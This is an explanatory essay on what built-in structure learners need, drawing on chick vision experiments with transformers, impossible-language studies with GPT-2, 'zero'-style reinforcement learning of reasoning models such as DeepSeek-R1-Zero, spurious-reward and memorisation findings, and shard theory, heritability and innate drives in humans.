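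Transformers could do the task too. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that they matched the chicks, though convolutional networks outscored them by 7.3%. The transformers learned by reducing this loss:

loss = −log [ (e^(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + e^(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)) / Σₖ e^(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here zₜ is the network's code for the image at time t, sim measures how similar two codes are, τ is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss is low when an image's code resembles those of the next two images, which follow within 300 milliseconds, and differs from those of the rest. The designers thus built in the assumption that things seen in quick succession are usually the same thing, though this assumption is useful well beyond vision.

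These studies are strong evidence against the view that a single object in a bare box gives a learner too little to work with. They are weaker evidence that networks learn as fast as chicks:

- The transformers went through 80,000 images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations. By the researchers' own rough estimate, a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week.
- The formula that told the objects apart learned from labelled pictures of both, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks got no labels and had seen only one object. Most of the networks still passed a test without labels, in which a decoder reconstructed the familiar object better than the new one.
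- Networks trained on video from cameras worn by adults going about their day did about as well as networks trained on the box. The test may therefore measure general visual features more than what a network learned about that particular object.

Apart from the smallest transformer, the networks trained to link successive images tended to do worse on the viewpoints that were harder for the chicks. Shared mistakes are better evidence of similar generalisation than similar scores. But the networks don't explain the chick's innate desire to be near the object.

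According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Whatever built-in structure chicks have, it is not enough for them to recognise a shape from its outline alone.

### Learning before birth

A nativist could reply that a chick's visual system is already well organised when it hatches. In newborn visual systems, early layers respond to edges, later layers respond to shapes, and neurons in later layers respond to larger areas of the scene. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) tested whether this organisation could come from experience before birth. Before an animal can see, its retina produces waves of spontaneous activity. The researchers trained transformers on simulated waves,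 and the networks developed all three features. When the researchers shuffled the order of the images, none of the features appeared.

Their conclusion that genes need not be given a central role in organising the visual system goes too far. The waves come from the developing retina, not from the outside world, and the simulator's settings came from recordings of real animals. If the brain learns its early organisation from these waves, evolution has supplied the training data instead of the wiring. The result is better evidence for an outer process that works by choosing data, and it makes "learned" and "innate" hard to separate, even in principle, in an animal that has not yet hatched.

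### What adults bring to a video game

Adults learn some new tasks far faster than machines do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of this speed comes from what people already know. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. Then they changed its appearance or controls while keeping the goal the same. A different group of 120 people played each main version without being told the goal.

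| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
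| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The general expectation that distinct things are worth investigating helped more than specific knowledge, such as what a key is for.

To check whether the changes had simply made the game visually harder, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program on versions of a smaller game. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve it, compared with about 3,000 for people. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to its convolutional network. A convolution assumes that the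 same pattern means the same thing everywhere, so this change removed the one visual prior the program had.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

The experiment shows that people learn the game quickly because they don't start from scratch, but it can't show how much of their prior knowledge is innate. Some of it, such as knowing that keys open doors, is learned. Dubey and colleagues note that the more useful expectations tend to appear earlier in infancy, with a basic notion of objects present by two months. This gives nativism some support, though infants could also have learned that notion in two months. Comparing an adult's two minutes of play with a program's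 4 million actions reveals little about their learning mechanisms, because the adult has had decades of other training.

### Language from a child's share of words

Language models learn grammar without built-in rules, but they usually read far more text than any child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, researchers try to train better models on less text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, limited to 10 million and 100 million words, and a new track that covers English, Dutch and Chinese. At 2 to 7 million words a year, a child would take between one and a half and five years to hear 10 million words, and at least 14 years to hear 100 million, so the larger limit is generous.

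Warstadt and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the first round's winning entries, which used a modified transformer called LTG-BERT, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This is evidence that a model can do well on the challenge's tests of grammar and understanding without that much data. Here design replaced data, since the winners' advantage came largely from a better architecture, though not from built-in rules of grammar.

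A model that does well on this little text may not tell us how children learn. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with a child-sized amount of data, the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights dominate the result. Unless researchers have independent reasons to think that children share these biases, the model's behaviour reflects its design as much as the language. This is a good objection to using such a model as a theory of the child. It matters less if researchers only want to know whether some learner without built-in grammar could succeed on that much text.

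In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths built a Bayesian model's prior into a neural network. The prior specifies how probable each possible language is before the learner has heard anything. They drew many artificial languages from it and trained a network on one after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it would learn the next language from only a few examples. The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from very little data, as the Bayesian model can, but it could also learn from ordinary English sentences, which the Bayesian model can't.

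The architecture was ordinary, so the faster learning came from the starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths thus separated a network's flexibility from its initial biases, which most comparisons mix together. A network can start with strong biases and still be able to learn patterns that go against them. The benefit was much clearer for the artificial languages than for English, which makes sense because the prior described languages like the artificial ones.

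### Languages that nobody could learn

If people have an innate universal grammar, there should be languages that they can't learn naturally. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) cites the linguist Andrea Moro, who defines an impossible language as one whose rules depend rigidly on a word's position in the sequence, such as a language that negates any sentence by putting "not" after the third word. It also describes an experiment with Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Researchers tried to teach him Berber and an invented language called Epun, which had some impossible rules. Neither he nor the control subjects could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure.

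Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, even fluent models lack a limit on learning that people have. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text into a range of impossible languages, trained copies of GPT-2 on each, and measured the models' perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The models trained on possible languages reached lower perplexities in fewer steps. The models also had more trouble learning a verb agreement rule when it involved counting.

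Critics have three main objections. The review *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) finds that models often learn real languages and many impossible ones equally well, and that the impossible languages they find hard are simply more complex or random. The hardest of Kallini and colleagues' languages shuffled each sentence's words at random. Ten different words can come in about 3.6 million orders, so shuffling can add up to 22 bits of noise to a ten-word sentence. That alone could multiply the perplexity by about 4.5, even for a perfect learner.

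*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites a second objection, from a reply by Hunter, that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones based on constituents, the nested phrases that real grammars use. Without that comparison, it remains possible that a model does better on English just because related words tend to be close together.

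Ziv and colleagues looked beyond English in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). They compared several languages with altered versions of each, using the lowest perplexity reached in training and the area under the learning curve. Each real language gave results similar to those of its own altered versions, and the models often found an impossible version easier. Models sensitive to the boundary between languages humans can and cannot learn should have separated the real languages from the impossible ones.

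*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found clear differences in the other direction. A small GPT-2 ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural language, compared with 1.63 and 1.81 on two constructed languages. But each language had only one training run, so the finding does little to offset the results across languages.

On balance, Ziv and colleagues have the better evidence. Transformers do prefer some patterns to others, but their preferences don't reliably separate possible languages from impossible ones. Even if they did, that would not show that nativism is right. Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, points out that a learner may have a general preference for regular rules, which would influence its grammar without being specific to language. A transformer that avoided counting in every domain would be an example.

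### Skill, speed and human-like generalisation

The evidence suggests that more data can replace built-in structure without reducing final skill, at least when that structure is specific to one domain. Vision transformers recognise photographs as well as convolutional networks do, and language models write grammatical English without a built-in grammar. These experiments all kept general structure, such as a good learning rule or a trainable architecture, and some reintroduced domain knowledge through data augmentation.

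The claim about speed is false as a general rule. Convolutional networks needed fewer images than the first vision transformers, Go-specific features reduced the computing time needed to train KataGo, and people slowed down more than tenfold without their usual visual cues. But better general-purpose designs have closed some of these gaps, so how much domain-specific structure a fast learner needs remains an open question. To find out, researchers could train networks on continuous recordings of what individual children see and hear, presenting each moment only once and varying only the built-in structure.

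Whether unstructured learners generalise as people do is the least settled of the three questions. The chick experiments suggest that they can on one simple visual task, but the work on impossible languages suggests that they don't in grammar. Better tests would examine mistakes, such as the extra "what" that some English-speaking children put in their questions, as well as scores. Researchers could also give adults and networks the same small artificial languages, matched for complexity and randomness but differing in whether their rules use phrases or word positions. Much of the argument currently depends on claims about what people can't learn, and there is much less direct evidence for those claims than there is about networks.

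## Language models trained "from zero"

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Since 2025, some researchers have borrowed "Zero" from its name for language models that learn to reason by trial and error. This training leaves out certain kinds of human example, but the models have already learned from an enormous amount of human text when it begins.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

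Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates worked answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning when it trained R1-Zero, introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

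R1-Zero practised on questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming tasks. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. The learning rule, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

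The method needs a model that already gets some answers right. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. This base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, an American maths competition. A model that gets a question right 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one of its 16 answers right. A network with random weights, choosing evenly among 100,000 tokens, would write any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

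Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 77.9%. The model's answers also got much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning the model developed by itself, and training at this stage did not include worked solutions. But DeepSeek also reports that the pretraining text contained a lot of maths and code, including "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have learned to use a habit already present in its pretraining data, rather than inventing one.

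DeepSeek's later model, R1, did start with thousands of worked examples, which people and another model had edited from R1-Zero's output. It scored 79.8% on the same test, so the examples don't seem to have hurt its performance.

### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still depended on tens of thousands of questions that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those too. One language model sets the problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program. Python runs the code to check that the problem works and that the answer is right.

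If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. The reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved seven times. Zhao and colleagues say they wanted to reward moderate difficulty, but this formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems the solver can still sometimes solve.

The system improved the average maths scores of two models with 7 billion weights by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. On average across maths and coding, it beat earlier "zero" models trained on human questions by 1.8 points.

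The choice of base model mattered a lot. A version pretrained for coding started 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in maths and finished 0.7 points ahead. Among coding models, the average gain was 5.7 points with 3 billion weights and 13.2 points with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero. The comparison is fair for how the two systems practice, since Python determines whether an attempt succeeded, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero. But the systems have very different starting points, as the table shows.

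| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "zero" leaves out | Human games | Worked solutions after pretraining | Worked solutions and outside questions after pretraining |
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained base model | Pretrained model |
| Practice material | Games against itself | Questions that people collected or generated | Problems that the model writes, of three types |
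| Input or prompt format | Layers showing the board | Instructions to reason first, then answer | The same format, plus a problem type and earlier examples |
| Checker | Rules of Go | Answer matching and code tests | Python |
| Reward | Winning | Correct answers and correct format | Difficulty for the proposer, correctness for the solver, with penalties for bad format |

"Zero" in a language model's name therefore means that people left something out of its later training, not that its weights started out random. The name is easy to misread, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) even describes R1-Zero as starting from "an untrained base model".

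### Rewarding answers at random

If the base model already has most of the skill, even a poor reward might bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. It initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
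| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a 50% probability for every answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But spurious rewards usually left scores flat or lowered them for Meta's Llama 3 models and for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

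Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the extra training, it did so in 65% of them, even though it had no way to run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the use of code to over 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any extra training. The same sentence lowered the score of a Llama model by 21.6 points. This is strong evidence that part of the gain came from more frequent use of a better method that the model already had.

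It is less clear why random rewards favour that method. GRPO limits how far one update can change each token's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit, called clipping, tends to reinforce whatever the model already does most often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, finding that random rewards mainly make the model's answers less varied.

### Had the model seen the test?

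Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested instead that random rewards might just have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers from its pretraining data. When they showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. It completed none from a newer set of problems, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining.

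The researchers then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's score, while random rewards gave no reliable gain and rewarding wrong answers made the score much worse. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on AIME 2025, which was newer than their models. Rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

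Part of the original gain may also have been an artefact of testing. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much better without the standard chat format, so some of the training only made up for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the same complaint about several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*.

Memorised tests can't be the full explanation, however. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which compares the competing explanations, concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

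### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

Correct rewards might also do little more than bring out skill the model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with trained ones using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on a single try, but has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

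They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found that most of its correct answers weren't lucky guesses. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, did not give models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

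The data are good evidence that these base models could do more than their usual scores suggested. The conclusion about new reasoning is harder to support, because a base model can produce a correct solution without having the skill to solve the problem. AlphaGo Zero's random network could also have played a brilliant game by chance, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play. If 250 moves are legal at each turn, it would choose a particular sequence of 100 moves about once in 10²⁴⁰ attempts. A success rate of one in 256 is much higher, but the difference is still one of degree.

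The training was also narrow. At the batch size Yue and colleagues report, the model would have seen each of its 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps, which may explain some of the lost range.

### Can longer training go further?

Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can take a model past its base model's limits, allowing it to solve problems that the base model never solved. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also supports this, since correct rewards took Qwen beyond their estimate of the base model's ceiling. But they suggest using 16 attempts to estimate that ceiling, which is a much less demanding test than 256.

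*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so in practice it cannot solve the problem, even though it has some skill at every step. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time.

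This seems to be the best reply to Yue and colleagues, and it also shows why the base model matters. With a success rate of one in a million, the model would almost never get a reward on the full problem, so it has to start with something easier. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that success depends on whether the base model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour.

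### The same training after more or less pretraining

The most informative recent experiment keeps the architecture fixed and varies the pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning added only 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% before reinforcement learning, but correct rewards then added 79.5 points on average, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

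The developers next trained OLMo 2 on selected high-quality and task-focused text. After only 5 billion tokens of this, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. The problems were new, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But the effect was erratic across the twelve versions from this stage, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain. Only three versions gained more than 10 points.

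In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. The best of 32 runs still raised the model's score from 20.5% to 68.5%, provided that the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The best run overstates how well the method works, because researchers need the right answers to identify it. Even so, the model could hardly have learned arithmetic from random tokens and rewards, so it must already have had most of the skill behind that score.

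After 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, random rewards could not bring out much skill, so most of the gain from correct rewards must have come from information about which answers were correct. But the same rewards barely helped the version with less pretraining, so it makes little sense to divide the 79.5 points between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

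## Whether human values are learned or inherited

AlphaZero's designers defined success before the program had played a game. Evolution did something similar for people by making sweet food pleasant and pain unpleasant from early in life. Adults also have values, meaning lasting goals and preferences, that go well beyond these responses, such as loyalty to a friend or a wish to get out of debt. In 2022, several researchers interested in AI began to argue about how much of these values comes from the genome.

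### Why the genome can't point to a thought

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes can't attach feelings directly to abstract ideas. To build in a fear of death, the genome would have to specify a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death. But people learn what death is, and the neurons that store the concept probably differ from one person to the next.

Turner compared this to the problem facing a programmer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained network will probably have some concept of a tree, but before training the programmer can't know which of the network's numbers will encode it, so they can't write code that looks it up.

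The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A built-in circuit can respond to a signal only if the genome can specify where in the brain to find it.
2. Signals from the senses arrive at predictable places, so the genome could, for instance, connect a simple detector for cute faces to cells in the eye.
3. Learned concepts have no predictable place.
4. So the genome can build in reactions to sights, sounds and tastes, but not to thoughts about death, infidelity or status.

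Turner's argument differs from Zador's genomic bottleneck, which concerns how much information the genome can hold. Turner's would still apply if the genome were a thousand times larger.

The third premise is the weakest. Brains develop in similar ways, so perhaps the concept of a person always has the same position relative to other concepts. Turner replied that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people store the concept would miss it in blind people, who still care about others. This is good evidence against a fixed location for that concept, but it doesn't cover every concept. Someone who agrees with Spelke that infants start with a system for representing agents would also deny that people have to learn the concept of an agent.

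The conclusion also leaves room for indirect methods. Wood's chicks, for example, became attached to the first object they saw. Outside a laboratory that object is usually the mother, so the genome doesn't need to contain a picture of her. Turner accepted that evolution can indirectly produce people who avoid death or favour their own group. His estimate of the chance that the genome directly detects several interesting kinds of thought went from 4% to 8%, and then to about 3%. One reason for the drop was research suggesting that pecking, which Konrad Lorenz had attributed to instinct, develops partly from movements that chicks make inside the egg.

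### Shard theory

If genes can't specify most values directly, those values need another explanation. Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed one called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and that certain situations activate.

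Its example is friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, their brain produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, these thoughts come up more readily in similar situations, and the person has a friendship shard. When several shards are active at once, each favours plans of the kind that used to bring its reward, and the person's decision is a compromise between them.

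The theory assumes that the cortex starts out with mostly random local connections, that it learns by predicting sensory input, and that fairly simple inherited circuits supply the rewards. Pope explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) how simple rewards can lead to more complex ones. If a dog trainer makes a sound before giving each treat, the sound eventually becomes rewarding too. Similarly, a person might start by enjoying a friend's smile, then come to enjoy the friend's company, and later the sight of the friend's handwriting.

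*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives a bigger role to language. It describes values as mainly verbal concepts, which people pick up from what others say and which affect behaviour partly through associations with simple rewards. On this view, a child could start to value honesty from the way adults talk about it, before getting any reward for telling the truth. The essay is speculative by its own account, going well beyond what neuroscientists have established, and the same is true of shard theory. Both describe plausible ways for values to form, but neither measures how much they form that way.

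### A part that learns and a part that steers

Pope and Turner took much of their view of the brain from Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume starts out sending useless signals and improves only by learning. This part, the Learning Subsystem, includes the cortex and the cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem because it sends rewards and other training signals to the part that learns.

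In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses this division to explain why people and squirrels want different things although their cortexes learn in roughly similar ways. A human brainstem might send a reward for gaining status, and a squirrel's might send one for burying nuts. He says this is oversimplified. In his theory, the Steering Subsystem can also produce behaviour on its own, as it presumably does when squirrels bury their first nuts without practice.

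Byrnes uses much the same reasoning as Turner to explain why the brain processes visual input twice. Mice run from a dark shape growing overhead because it is often a diving bird. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which cells will do so. It therefore encodes a second, cruder detector in the brainstem and connects it to the circuits for running away.

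This theory leaves a great deal innate. Byrnes's list of things that the Steering Subsystem probably supplies includes:

- fears of heights and snakes;
- tastes in food, landscapes and mates;
- reactions to pain and to the sound of screaming;
- curiosity, and a tendency to attend to faces and speech;
- the drives behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of justice.

The Learning Subsystem also inherits its learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes writes that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would count as learning from scratch, though he doesn't think the cortex is like that.

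A behaviour can be both innate and learned from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits the ability to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It would learn by trial and error to produce the song its brainstem rewards, without needing to hear another bird. AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way, from its own attempts and a fixed rule for scoring them.

If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a newborn does must come from the Steering Subsystem or from learning in the womb. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face or limbs at birth. This supports his theory, but experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, or just do it in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights. Experiments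 on older infants are also hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists share his view. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses it and suggests that AI researchers can learn the most from how the steering part trains the learning part.

### What heritability can show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory in October 2022 for being close to a blank-slate theory. His main evidence came from behaviour genetics, which studies why people differ. Its central measure is heritability:

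h² = variation associated with genetic differences / total variation

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share almost all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose political attitudes correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.4. This estimate assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect those attitudes.

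Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 2,748 publications on twins, covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49. He also cited evidence that moral, religious and economic values are heritable, and that the heritability of political values is about 0.4. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference.

These results are strong evidence against a theory in which everyone inherits the same rewards and upbringing explains the rest, but Pope and Turner don't hold that theory. Pope told AXRP that he expects genes and environment to have about equal influence on almost any trait, including values. He disputes how genes exert that influence. For example, genes that make sugar more rewarding can make a child fonder of ice cream without specifying a circuit for ice cream.

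Religion is harder to explain this way, as Pope admits. He suggests that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds awe, and that people who find it more rewarding might take more interest in religion. This could be true, but he offers no evidence for it.

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a group comes from genetic differences, so it can't show whether people inherited the trait, or by which of these routes genes influence it. Genes give nearly everyone five fingers on each hand, but the number of fingers has a low heritability because many adults with missing fingers lost them in accidents. If everyone inherited an equally strong desire for company, its heritability would be zero.

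Heritability estimates also change with the environment, as Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance implies. If schools and media became more alike, the heritability of political values could rise even though the genes' effects stayed the same. Most twin studies also compare people within one culture, so they miss whatever that culture teaches everyone.

Turner responded to evidence that values are heritable by pointing out that mathematical skill is heritable too. Our ancestors did not do algebra, so the genome is unlikely to contain a circuit for it. Genes may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, and people happen to use those regions for mathematics. This is a convincing argument against inferring from heritability that the genome specifies a value directly, but it does not show that any particular value develops in this way.

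Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age, from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood for intelligence. He thought shard theory implied the reverse, since genes would set up the rewards before birth and experience would then take over. Byrnes answered that people need time to find the ways of living that suit their inherited rewards. A child whose genes would make authoritarian ideas appealing may not encounter any until much later. The rewards also change as the body develops, most obviously at puberty. Rising heritability therefore fits either account.

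Miller objected to Turner's genome argument, saying that the genome doesn't have to search a brain for a concept, just as it doesn't have to search a body for a spine, because genes vary and natural selection keeps the variants that work. This describes evolution correctly, but Turner was asking what kind of circuit the genes could build. A learned concept may not form in the same place in every brain, as a spine does in every embryo.

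Miller's point about explanation is stronger. Biologists have learned a great deal by asking what problem a behaviour solved for an animal's ancestors, and shard theory makes little use of this method. Researchers who label jealousy as learned may stop looking for its function. Shard theorists need a list of inherited rewards, and studying evolved functions is a sensible way to find candidates.

### Kindness and the machinery behind it

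Eliezer Yudkowsky made a case for inheritance in 2008 that does not depend on statistics. His essay "Detached Lever Fallacy" is named for the mistake of removing a lever from one spaceship's control panel and expecting it to work in another. The lever does nothing by itself because the machinery it controls is behind the panel.

Children who are treated kindly often grow up kind. Yudkowsky argued that this happens only because children are built to respond to kindness in that way, and that the same treatment could have a different effect, or none, on a creature built differently. He was warning people who hoped to make an AI system good by bringing it up lovingly.

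In foster experiments, deer mouse pups raised by another species still dig their own species' burrows. Byrnes argues that intelligence alone doesn't make people care about others, since some sociopaths understand the world and other people well but seem to lack the usual social instincts. He bases this partly on people he has known, so it is weak evidence about their upbringing.

Yudkowsky is right that upbringing needs some inherited machinery to work on, but his argument doesn't show how specialised that machinery has to be. A child in an English-speaking home learns English and the family's cat doesn't, but that doesn't mean English is innate. Children may inherit a specific program for returning kindness with trust and cruelty with suspicion, or they may inherit a reward for approval and a general ability to learn what earns it. Pope and Turner could accept the second possibility without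 changing their theory.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment in 2013 that separates what an animal has learned from what it currently wants. A lever appeared in a rat's cage, and the rat then got a squirt of extremely salty water in its mouth. The rats came to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium deficiency.

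When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They got no salt during this test and had never tasted salt while they needed it. The need itself was almost certainly new to them. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium because their food contains plenty.

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning can't produce this result. Suppose the rat's brain stores a single value V for the lever, and each trial moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward r, which is −1 for a disgusting taste:

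V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

Starting from zero, V falls to about −0.88 after 20 trials. In the test nothing comes out, so r is 0. The first trial raises V only to −0.79, so the rat should still avoid the lever.

Suppose the brain stores how strongly the lever predicts salt, p = 0.88, while an inherited system sets the current worth of salt, w. If w is −1 when the body has enough sodium and +1 when it has too little, then the lever's value, p × w, changes from −0.88 to +0.88 without further learning when sodium runs low.

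Pope explained the experiment similarly on AXRP. The genome sets up a predictor for the taste of salt, and the rat learns which things in its surroundings lead to that taste. Pope calls the result a learned pointer. When sodium runs low, an inherited rule attracts the rat to whatever the pointer picks out. This avoids Turner's problem, since the genome doesn't need any information about levers.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that past rewards alone determine what an animal wants, because every reward connected with this lever had been negative. It is also evidence against the idea that the genome fully specifies each desire, because rats don't inherit an interest in levers.

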